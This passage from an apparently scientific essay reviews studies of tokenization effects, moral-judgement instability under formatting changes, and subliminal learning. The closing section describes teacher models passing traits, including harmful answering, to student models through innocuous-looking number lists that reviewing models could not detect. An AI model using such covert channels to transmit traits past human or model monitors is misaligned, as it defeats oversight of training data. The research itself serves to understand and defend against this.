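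Gurnee and colleagues propose thinking of a model's early layers as perception, and they used their findings to design something like a visual illusion. They inserted "@@" into a line without changing its length. Claude had given a line break a probability of 79%, but after the insertion it no longer predicted one reliably. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the "@@". In one common format for listing code changes, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to restart counting, and Claude seems to have mistakenly done the same here.

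The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly symbols used in code. The illusion also worked when they asked Claude directly which of two lines was shorter.

In both this case and human illusions, a learned expectation distorts an estimate, though the researchers say they are not claiming a direct analogy. Two at-signs can change where a line ends because Claude misapplies a reading habit. The effect would baffle someone who saw only the output, but its cause is ordinary and gives no reason to doubt that Claude understands what the line is about. The evidence comes from one model and one task, though. A follow-up on open models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

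### What ordinary tokens do to meaning

Chatbots hardly ever receive re-split text, because the tokenizer always produces the canonical tokenization. The perceptual view would have a bigger problem if ordinary tokens affected what words mean to a model. Haslett tested this in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (2025) with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, mainly on Chinese characters.

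Most Chinese characters contain a semantic radical, a component that often hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎), for example, both contain the "grass" radical. Computers usually store a character as three bytes, and the people who assigned these codes arranged the characters by radical, so characters with the same radical often begin with the same bytes and therefore the same token. But the match is imperfect, so Haslett could separate the effect of the token from the effect of the radical. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, "camel" (骆), which contains the "horse" radical, shares its first token with "tailbone" (骶), which has a different radical, but not with another character that contains the "horse" radical.

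When Haslett asked whether two characters had the same radical, GPT-4o and Llama 3 said yes more often to pairs that shared only a token than to pairs that shared only a radical. This question is about how characters are written, so the result is only weak evidence against the perceptual view. Haslett then asked the models to rate how similar two characters were in meaning, from 1 to 5, without mentioning radicals. All three models gave higher ratings to pairs whose characters began with the same token. The difference was about a quarter of a point for GPT-4o and three-quarters of a point for Llama 3, after allowing for shared radicals and for how similarly people use the two characters in text.

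Haslett found a smaller effect of the same kind in European languages. In one question, GPT-4 had to pick the odd one out of "fermenting", "professing", "captioning", "enveloping" and "whimpering". All five end in "-ing", but the last token is "ing" in the first four and "pering" in "whimpering". GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose the word with the different last token 34% of the time and Llama 3 chose it 26% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. When one word really did have a different ending, GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose it more than 90% of the time.

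No human reader would single out "whimpering" because of where a tokenizer had cut it. But when a question has no good answer, a model may use whatever slight difference it can find. The Chinese result has a similar limitation. GPT-4o and Llama 3 have single tokens for most common characters, so the tests used mostly rare ones, which the models had probably learned little about. People also guess the meaning of a rare word from its parts. Haslett remarks that the mistakes are ironically a sign of intelligence, because the models have learned a useful pattern and sometimes misapply it. Neither experiment shows that tokenization distorts the meaning of a word that a model has learned well.

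Larger vocabularies, which give more characters their own token, would remove both these misleading cues and the useful ones. When two characters had the same radical, GPT-4 correctly identified the match 99% of the time if each character was three tokens, but only 22% of the time if each was a single token. The single-token characters were much more common, so they should have been easier for GPT-4.

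Haslett, Chan and Hsiao, in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, extended the comparison to 17 languages and to human readers. GPT-4o and Llama 3 again treated words that shared a token as more similar than they should have. In Llama 3, this effect was still visible in the hidden states at layer 12 of 32, well after the model should have identified the word. However, the researchers averaged over all the tokens in each word. If the model stores the whole word's meaning mainly at the last token, a shared earlier token could keep the averages similar without affecting that meaning.

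The data on people came from experiments in which participants decided as quickly as they could whether a string of letters was a word. French speakers recognized "morphine" in 628 milliseconds after seeing "aspirine", compared with 690 after "conclusion". "Morphine" and "aspirine" are related in meaning, but they also both end in the token "ine". Across the 17 languages, people recognized a word faster if the previous word had ended with the same token, and the gain was larger than when the two words shared an ending of the same length that wasn't a token.

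Haslett and colleagues left English out of this analysis because almost none of its word pairs shared a token, and used a word-association task for English instead. People who can't think of a word related in meaning sometimes answer with one that sounds similar, such as "urinal" for "diurnal". The letters these pairs shared tended to match tokens rather than other strings.

Byte-pair encoding only counts which pieces of text occur together, but it seems to find chunks that people also use when they read. Haslett and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that tokens could therefore make models process words more like people do. If they are right, tokens' influence on a model isn't alien in itself. But the human data concern how quickly people recognize a word. Someone who reads "morphine" faster because of its ending doesn't conclude that it is closer in meaning to every other word ending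 in "-ine", whereas the models partly treat it that way.

### Can a model tell what rhymes?

Tokens hide a word's sound even more thoroughly than its spelling. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a model's hidden states if two words rhymed. They used 200 rhyming pairs whose last three letters differed, such as "night" and "kite", and 200 pairs that didn't rhyme. They then repeated the test with a slash between adjacent letters, which forces the tokenizer to give each letter its own token.

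| Model | Normal tokens | With slashes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 85.1% |

*Accuracy of the classifier at the best of six depths in each model. Guessing would get 50%.*

The slashes lowered accuracy at Llama's input layer from 72.5% to 56.3%, so the improvement must come from how the model processes the letters after that layer. ByT5, which reads bytes, reached 81.0%, about the same as the normally tokenized Llama, which has more than ten times ByT5's 580 million parameters. Splitting text into letters makes it easier for a model to represent how words sound.

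These results complicate the excuse that GPT-3 rhymed badly because its training left out sounds that no prompt could restore. These newer models have a good deal of information about rhyme when given ordinary tokens, and spacing out the letters immediately adds more. But a classifier may find information that the model never uses, so this doesn't show that the models could write better verse. Liao and Shi also trained a model on pronunciations, which improved it on three tasks involving sound but lowered its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by about one percentage point each.

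### Replacing the part that reads

If reading and understanding are separate in a language model, we should be able to replace the part that reads and keep the rest. Minixhofer and colleagues did something close to this when they converted Olmo 3 into Bolmo. They replaced the tokenizer with a small network that reads bytes, groups them into short patches and passes one vector per patch to Olmo's original layers.

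At first they kept the original layers fixed and trained only the new parts, to make the hidden states four layers into the original model match those that ordinary tokens produce. Then they trained the whole model together on 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text, less than 1% of what developers typically use to train a model from scratch. Some of that text was spelling exercises, so the fairest comparison is with an Olmo 3 that kept its tokenizer and received the same extra training.

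| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with the extra training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and editing letters | 56.9% | 72.9% | 78.6% |
| Science questions | 66.3% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| Other multiple-choice questions | 77.7% | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| Mathematics | 55.3% | 49.8% | 48.9% |
| Everyday social situations | 80.4% | 79.2% | 79.1% |

Bolmo gained 21.7 points on spelling, 16 from the extra training and only 5.7 from reading bytes. It still got more than a fifth of the spelling questions wrong. Its other knowledge stayed almost the same. The largest loss was in mathematics, where Olmo 3, which kept its tokenizer, lost nearly as much.

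A second experiment with Bolmo is more relevant to how a model behaves. The developers of Olmo 3 had trained another copy of that model to follow instructions. Minixhofer and colleagues calculated how this training had changed each number in Olmo's layers and added the same changes to the corresponding layers of Bolmo. Without further training, Bolmo's score on a test of following instructions rose from 31.1% to 67.4%. The trained copy of Olmo 3 scored 66.9%.

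A behavior that one model learned while reading tokens therefore worked in another that reads bytes. This is strong evidence that the behavior can be separated from the way a model reads text. However, the method depends on a trained model's inner layers still working with the original embeddings, and Minixhofer and colleagues found that this isn't true of every model. Following instructions is also very different from having values. But developers use similar late training to shape a chatbot's values, so it would be worth testing whether those transfer too.

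Bolmo is less useful for finding out whether tokens affect what a model learns. Its inner layers learned almost everything from tokens, and its new parts learned to imitate the old ones. It also keeps Olmo 3's token embeddings and adds them to the byte vectors. Bolmo would therefore have inherited any strange concepts that Olmo 3 acquired by learning from tokens.

Models that read bytes from the start of training avoid this problem. Two examples are the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which groups bytes into patches and starts a new one where the next byte is hard to predict, and H-Net, which learns where to divide the text. BLT did better than Olmo 3 on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (67.3% to 60.3%) but much worse on social science (54.0% to 75.2%). Two versions of H-Net scored 17.4% and 24.2% on spelling, while a small token-based model scored 27.5%. These models all learned from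 different text, so the differences in their scores can't be attributed to bytes. Still, the scores show that a model can learn a lot about the world without tokens.

Minixhofer and colleagues don't report a separate moral judgement score for any of these models. Their closest test is a set of questions about everyday social situations. BLT scored 50.6% on it, while EvaByte, another model trained on bytes from the start, scored 79.6%, close to Olmo 3's 80.4%. Since EvaByte nearly matched Olmo 3, using bytes probably doesn't explain BLT's lower score.

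A better test of values would give the same moral dilemmas to Bolmo and to the Olmo 3 that had the same extra training. Two models that differ only in the random choices made during training will still disagree about some dilemmas, so the test would also need a second Olmo 3 to measure how much disagreement is normal.

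## Whether formatting changes a model's moral judgements

Models' verdicts on questions about blame change fairly often with formatting, such as whether the options are labelled A and B or 1 and 2, or whether the question asks for the verdict before or after the explanation. The perceptual view predicts that a model will reach the same verdict each time, at least on clear cases, because formatting doesn't change what anyone in the story did. Most of the changes come in cases where the model was close to undecided, but some models also reverse themselves on cases that few people would find difficult.

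### How often a model disagrees with itself

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests four models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Each model chose one of five verdicts on each post: the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. Another model then rewrote every post in eleven ways, and the four models judged the rewrites, giving 129,156 verdicts to compare with those on the originals.

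Language models generate text partly at random, so their verdict on a post can change even when the post is the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore ran each original post three times to get a baseline for comparison.

| Model | Three runs of the same post don't all match | Verdict flips after a surface edit | Verdict flips after a change of narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
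| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

The surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. These edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat this as noise because it falls within the range of the models' own inconsistency rates, which were 4% to 13% of posts.

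That comparison overstates how many verdicts randomness would flip. Suppose a model departs from its usual verdict on a post with probability $p$. Three runs then fail to match with probability $3p(1-p)$, while a single new run differs from the usual verdict with probability $p$. At $p = 0.1$, that is 27% against 10%. Each edited post got one run, so randomness alone should flip only about a third to two-thirds as many verdicts as the first column suggests, or roughly 3% to 5.5% overall. The edits probably had a small effect too. It is clearest in GPT-4.1, where randomness would explain a flip rate of 1% to 3%, while DeepSeek's flips could all be noise.

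These edits changed sentences and details but did not change how the rest of the text was tokenized. At least one edit removed a relevant detail, the narrator's height and weight in a post about body image. The result shows that models mostly ignore incidental details, but it doesn't test how they handle input-level quirks.

The effect attributed to changing the narrator is much larger, but most of it appeared even when the post stayed in the first person. In one version, the rewriting model put the post into the third person and called the narrator "the main person", and 27.3% of verdicts flipped. The other version kept the first person and mainly removed references to Reddit, so "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?", and 21.3% of verdicts flipped. Both versions also changed the answer labels, replacing "You're the Asshole"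 with a statement that someone was at fault. A person can be at fault in a quarrel without being an asshole, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct answers to a different question.

The flips were also concentrated in doubtful cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about 200 of the posts fifteen times and measured how widely its verdicts spread, using normalized entropy:

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k$$

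Here $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave verdict $k$. The score is 0 if all the runs agree and 1 if they spread evenly over the five verdicts. A model that gives one verdict twelve times and another three times scores 0.31. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.04 and DeepSeek 0.16. Posts with a higher score flipped more often after a rewrite, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Verdicts that blamed the other person flipped 8.9% of the time, and verdicts that blamed no one flipped at least three times as often. (The paper gives 30% for these in one place and 54% in another.)

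In one doubtful case, a man writes a post about questioning his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one when the post ended with a question, but three blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The new ending is a social cue, so the change in verdicts isn't an input-level quirk either. Many human readers would also like him less.

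### Changing the task around the story

A second experiment in the same study comes closer to layout. It used 1,200 of the posts and rewrites and left their text alone. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first, and another moved the instructions into the system message, leaving only the story in the user's turn. On the 100 original posts in the sample, each alternative changed about 23% of the standard verdicts. Over the whole sample, two of these structured layouts agreed 67.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by luck:

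$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The study reports a kappa of 0.55, which implies that chance alone would produce 28% agreement. The layouts therefore agreed a little over half as much as they could have beyond chance.

These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary posts. The sample had equal numbers of each of four verdicts, but in the full collection more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person. Those verdicts are the most stable. The sample was also chosen using a single run of GPT-4.1.

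Even so, randomness can't easily explain GPT-4.1's results. Its verdicts were the most consistent of the four models' when the same prompt was repeated, yet moving the instructions to the system message changed 39% of them, compared with 11% of Claude's. The two printed versions of the instructions differ slightly, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe them as identical. For example, the system version omits the sentence "Nobody needs to be held accountable" from the definition of the verdict that no one is to blame. Such small differences are unlikely to account for most of the 39%.

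In the study, only 35.7% of cases received the same verdict in all three layouts, but one of those layouts gave the model the story with no instructions. Among the three structured layouts, the verdicts all matched in 59% to 68% of cases, depending on the model.

In the free-form layout, models often gave sympathy and practical advice without assigning blame, and another model sorted each reply into one of the five verdicts. Two human raters who sorted a validation sample agreed on only 66% of replies, though they agreed on 89% when deciding only whether the reply blamed the narrator. The sorting model put 40% of replies under "no verdict", while the human raters put 15% to 19% there. Some of the disagreement between layouts must therefore come from the sorting.

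The share of replies that blamed the narrator alone also fell, from 38.2% with the standard prompt to 9.2% in free form, and sorting errors alone can't easily explain a fall that large. But this doesn't show that the models judged the narrator differently, because the free-form prompt didn't ask for a ruling. A person who would vote against a stranger might well be gentler when the stranger asks for advice.

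Letting the models reason first made their verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave matching verdicts in all three structured layouts 67.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 58.6% and 61.3%. If the instability came only from answering hastily, reasoning should have helped more.

### What a yes or no can hide

Smaller changes can also affect moral answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld, because the presentation of the options had distorted the results.

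A related problem affects yes-or-no questions. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that most models leaned toward answering "no" to moral dilemmas. A model with this bias will answer "no" both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it, so its advice depends on which question the user asks.

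A model that answers "no" to a moral question may be favouring the word itself, the option printed last, or disagreement with whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026) separated these biases in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* by asking about both approval and opposition, reversing the printed order, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. The study tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas and collected 1.35 million answers. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias toward either word, but it had a bias of 0.42 toward agreeing with the question, whatever the question proposed and whichever symbols stood for the answers.

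To find out whether there was a stable judgement underneath, Huang also had the models rate each course of action separately on numerical scales, with 24 combinations of scale and wording. The difference between the two courses' ratings gives the model's stance, $\theta$, from −1 to 1. A simple formula then relates this stance to the yes-or-no answers:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

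The same push from formatting can reverse a nearly balanced judgement but hardly affect a firm one. The probability that the model endorses a course is $p_+$ when the format favours that course and $p_-$ when it favours the other one. The size of the format's push is $m$, and $s$ is how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. If $m$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.2, then with a stance of 0.1, $p_+$ is 88% and $p_-$ is 27%. With a stance of 0.9, $p_+$ is more than 99% and $p_-$ is 95%.

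The models' answers broadly followed this pattern. Their ratings were fairly consistent, typically varying by 0.14 between equivalent forms. When the models wrote their decisions in their own words, 97.5% of the replies clearly chose one course. Two families of judge models almost always agreed on which course a reply had chosen. Across the dilemmas, these choices correlated with the ratings at a median of 0.87. Free-form answers worked much better here than in the Reddit study, probably because the models had two definite courses to choose between.

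This is the best evidence that a model can have a stable moral judgement that some formats measure badly. However, a "near tie" can cover many cases. For some models, the format shifted answers by as much as 0.4, enough to reverse the verdict on any dilemma with a stance between −0.4 and 0.4, which is two-fifths of the scale. The 20 dilemmas were also well known, so the training data may have included discussions of them, making the models' judgements more stable than they would be on new dilemmas.

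### Averages that are steadier than answers

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, January 2026), led by a different Huang, found much more stability. Ten models read 3,000 scenarios from Reddit and chose between actions that each expressed a different value. The values were the ten basic ones in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, security and power. When the researchers rewrote the prompt in five ways, the rate at which a model chose each value typically varied by only 2.5% of its average, or about 0.3 percentage points for a value chosen 12% of the time. Answers to a standard values questionnaire varied more, by 9.3%, but each model's results in English and Chinese still correlated at 0.95 or more.

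These profiles combine thousands of choices, so they can hide changes in individual answers, as the averages did in Hua and colleagues' tests. Two ways of measuring values can also disagree even when the profile is steady. The values models endorsed on the questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with those expressed in their choices. People also show a gap between stated values and choices, with a correlation of 0.41.

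*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) is mainly about averages. Five models read pairs of one-sentence wrongs and chose the worse one. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The six sets of seven wrongs ranged from most to least severe, and the models saw every pair in both orders.

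The researchers looked for transitivity. If a model judges that $x$ is worse than $y$ and $y$ is worse than $z$, it should also judge that $x$ is worse than $z$. Otherwise no ranking of the wrongs can describe its choices. Models give probabilities rather than fixed choices, so the basic test was whether some ranking satisfied

$$P_{xy} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ ranks above } y$$

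where $P_{xy}$ is the probability that the model calls $x$ worse than $y$. With five models, six sets and two orders, there were 60 results, and 36 of them passed. Only 8 passed when the threshold was 0.9. This is much better than chance, since only 0.24% of all possible patterns of choices among seven wrongs fit a ranking.

However, reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This count is strict, because one changed preference between two similar wrongs can be enough. The large changes are more worrying. In one set, Grok first ranked a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel as the worst of the seven, and a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team as the least bad. With the order reversed, Grok ranked the bake sale as worse than both running over the squirrel and eating pizza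 off a corpse.

This is almost the reversal that a habit of choosing by position would produce. If a fixed list decided which wrong came first, a model that always answered "1" would copy its ranking from the list, pass the transitivity test perfectly, and reverse the ranking when the order was swapped. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a model has a moral ranking, as Wasson and colleagues accept. The scoring problem that Hua and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests is unlikely to explain the result, because the two answer labels received at least 98% of the probability on average. However, the models had to answer without reasoning first.

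When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models had a clear ranking. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people had in an earlier study. But the average rankings for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of those models' rankings from individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an artifact of averaging.

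Averaging can make inconsistent choices look consistent. Suppose a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$ in one format, and the exact opposite in the other. Neither set of choices fits a ranking, but the average is a 50% chance for every pair, which is compatible with any ranking. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because contradictions that cancelled out wouldn't give four models nearly the same ranking. The human raters who supplied the severity scores had also judged the physical-care example worse than the loyalty example in every set. The averages may therefore reflect the models' real sense of how bad each wrong is, which the effects of position obscure in individual answers.

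### How people's moral answers change

People's moral judgements also depend on how someone asks for them. Wasson and colleagues cite experiments in which answers changed with the order of the scenarios or the wording of the question. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* argues that people's moral ratings are meaningful only relative to other cases, just as a dog may be big for a house pet but not for a mammal. A low rating for a serious wrong may show only that the rater was comparing it with something worse.

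*Knowing But Not Doing* gives a rough measure of how consistent people are. Its human participants saw five of their scenarios again with the options reordered, and chose the same action only 69.4% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. This is close to the 67.6% agreement between layouts in the Reddit study, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The questionnaire was also estimated to take two hours, so participants may have forgotten their first answers or stopped caring.

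The best-known human case involves language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) credits Costa and colleagues (2014) with early evidence that people's moral judgements can change when they use a foreign language, often toward saving the greater number. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) found this change in the footbridge dilemma but not in the trolley dilemma. The first requires pushing one person into the path of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing five, while the second requires only pulling a switch that diverts the trolley toward one person.

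Later evidence suggests the effect is real but slight. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, reports a meta-analysis that found the effect only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, where it was still smaller than what psychologists conventionally call a small effect.

Geipel and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit the perceptual view. A foreign language dulled people's emotions in both dilemmas, so duller emotions couldn't explain why only one judgement changed. They propose that using a foreign language reduces people's access to what they know about social and moral norms. On this account, a person who would push a stranger when asked in Spanish but not when asked in English has the same values in both languages, but finds some of them harder to use in Spanish.

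Changing the language also affects models' moral judgements, and it changes the tokens as well as the words. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open models in six languages and found that their moral judgements differed substantially between languages. The models usually did best in English, even when the correct answers came from Chinese speakers. This looks more like a weaker grasp of the other languages than a different morality for each. The differences are also compatible with the steady questionnaire results in English and Chinese, because those results came from stronger models and measured overall priorities rather than judgements of individual cases.

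Few studies directly compare how people and models respond to formatting changes. Cheung and colleagues come closest, since they gave both the same reworded questions. People, unlike the models, had no general lean toward "no", and this difference persisted in a further study of everyday dilemmas with 491 participants. But rewording a question doesn't change its layout. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave people and models identical questions in an identical format, but tested for effects of order and labels only in the models. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, also surveyed people, but they averaged the models' answers over three question formats and both orders of the options, which removes the effect of layout by design.

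None of these studies tests people and models on the same layout changes. Wasson and colleagues say it is unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than people. The result for "no" suggests that at least one such effect is much larger in models.

### Noise in the asking or no settled value

Unstable verdicts could mean that a model has a view of each case and the format distorts its answer. They could also mean that it has no view until the format supplies one, in which case an average over formats is the researcher's construction. Huang leans toward the first reading, while Van Nuenen and Sachdeva lean toward the second and conclude that story and task together produce the verdict.

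Huang's results are the strongest support for treating the flips as noise, because ratings from separate questions that didn't ask for a yes or no predicted which yes-or-no answers would hold. It would be hard to explain why ratings, written decisions and balanced yes-or-no questions agreed so well if the models had no view. The flips were also concentrated in doubtful Reddit posts, which is weaker support for the same conclusion. Many of those posts describe quarrels about which sensible people might disagree, so even a reader with good values could hesitate.

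Some evidence also suggests that models' moral judgements depend no more on the form of the input than their other judgements do. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rephrased questions without changing their content, as a control for their main experiment. Across three small models, rephrasing changed an average of about 12% of choices in moral dilemmas, 17% in court cases and 25% in medical triage. The questions weren't matched for difficulty, so the comparison is limited.

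The Grok reversal and GPT-4.1's response to moved instructions favour the other reading. Running over a squirrel for no reason is about as clear a case of gratuitous cruelty as these tests contain, yet Grok's verdict on it changed with the order of the sentences, contrary to the perceptual view's prediction. A defender of that view can say that Grok understood the cruelty but answered by position anyway, as the small models in Datta and colleagues' experiments seem to have counted letters correctly and then suppressed the count. That is possible, but to confirm it researchers would have to check whether Grok's hidden states represent the squirrel's death as worse than the bake sale in both orders.

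A model's moral judgements can be stable without being humanlike. In Huang's experiment, Gemini 3 Flash ordered the dilemmas differently from the other models, and its order stayed the same however the questions were presented. Stability is evidence that a model has a view, but finding out whether that view is humanlike requires comparing it with people's views.

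## Whether values can pass through tokens and formats that carry no meaning

Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that training a model on lists of numbers can make it fond of owls. The perceptual view's prediction that a model learns only from what a text means is wrong as it stands. How much this weakens the rest of the view depends on what the numbers pass on and how.

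### Learning to love owls from numbers

The experiment starts with two copies of one model. The first copy, the teacher, gets a system prompt (its standing instructions) telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. Researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then train the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists, typically 10,000 or more, without the owl prompt. After training, the student names owls as its favourite animal more often than it did before.

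Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when it had acquired its trait through training instead of a prompt. Teachers could also pass on harmful tendencies. To look for hidden meaning in the lists, the researchers had other language models examine them and also put them into a model's prompt, but neither method revealed the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect, so it can't depend only on how often each number appears.

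Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, repeated the experiment with two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters:

| Trait of the teacher | Qwen student, before → after | Llama student, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gives harmful answers | 0% → 29.5% | 0% → 0.6% |
| Loves owls | 1.1% → 30.7% | 1.0% → 17.8% |
| Loves whales | 0.6% → 48.1% | 0.5% → 0.6% |
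| Loves dogs | 10.3% → 28.9% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Loves cats | 1.7% → 6.5% | 0.1% → 0.3% |

*Share of answers that showed the trait.*

The animal results varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 30 points for whales in Qwen. The results for harmful answers varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two other groups got conflicting results with the same Llama model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) found no effect. Hadley and Gultepe (*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, 2026) chose their training settings by trial and error, and their students named the teacher's animal almost every time.

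For the numbers to carry anything, the owl prompt must slightly change which ones the teacher writes. Liu and colleagues measure this for a reply $r$ by how much likelier the prompt makes it:

$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{owl prompt}) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

A single reply can have a negative $G$, but the average over the teacher's own replies is always positive if the prompt changes the probabilities at all. Suppose the owl prompt raises the share of numbers ending in 7 from 10% to 11% and changes nothing else. The average $G$ is then about 0.0005 per number, far too little for a reader to notice. Over 100,000 numbers it adds up to 54, which means odds of $e^{54}$ to one that the teacher had the owl prompt. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the $G$ of one reply hardly predicted its effect on the student (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27), but the average $G$ of a group of replies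 predicted much better how far the student had moved after 200 steps of training (0.77 to 0.85).

### What the student picks up

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for why a statistical trace in the numbers leads the student to like owls and not merely to write more sevens. They found that a prompt about loving cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the teacher's hidden states. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its number lists, the students acquired almost none of the trait. Students trained in the usual way had learned a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of their new preference.

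The vector mainly affects what the model writes about animals. But a model uses the same layers for every subject, so the vector also changes which numbers it chooses, in ways unrelated to cats. A student trained to reproduce those changes can do so by learning the vector, which also gives it the fondness for cats. This also explains why some traits don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector didn't make the model name the animal, and neither did training on the numbers. The explanation may not hold for every model, since Hadley and Gultepe found no such vector in the students of prompted teachers in either of the two models they tested.

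If Blank and colleagues are right, the student acquires an ordinary representation of liking cats from numbers that are meaningless to a reader. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found further evidence that the effects of such training follow connections in meaning that a person would recognize. They gave each teacher one favourite from a set of 30 colours, animals and cities, then measured how the student's liking for all 30 changed. In 75% of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56% a closely related one did. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

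However, teacher models often pass on something less than a value. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some student models on numbers from teachers that expressed hatred of the thing in question.

| Subject | Teacher loves it | Teacher hates it |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 42% | 39% |
| Owls | 9% | 0% |
| Crimson | 65% | 3% |

*Share of answers in which the student named the subject as one it loved or as its favourite.*

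The original model named cats 8% of the time, so a teacher that hated cats made its students fonder of them. Those students seem to have picked up the subject without the attitude, as if cats had just become the first animal to come to mind. The attitude did carry over with owls and crimson. It is harder to see how picking up only the subject could produce the harmful answers in Liu and colleagues' Qwen students, but Amjith and colleagues didn't test harmful traits. A suitable control would be a teacher that constantly thinks about cruelty and condemns it.

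### Why the teacher and student usually have to match

Cloud and colleagues found that traits largely failed to pass between different base models. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma, training each student on the lists that looked most promising for it. Qwen students of a harmful Qwen teacher gave harmful answers 45% of the time, but no student exceeded 1% when its teacher was a different model. Students of a teacher that favored owls named owls 7% to 29% of the time when both were the same model, and at most 2.1% of the time when they were different models.

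This counts against the idea that the numbers contain a secret message about owls, because another capable model should then be able to read it. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher got its trait from a small change $\Delta$ to the weights that it shares with the student, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in those weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of training to imitate them changes the student's weights by

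$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

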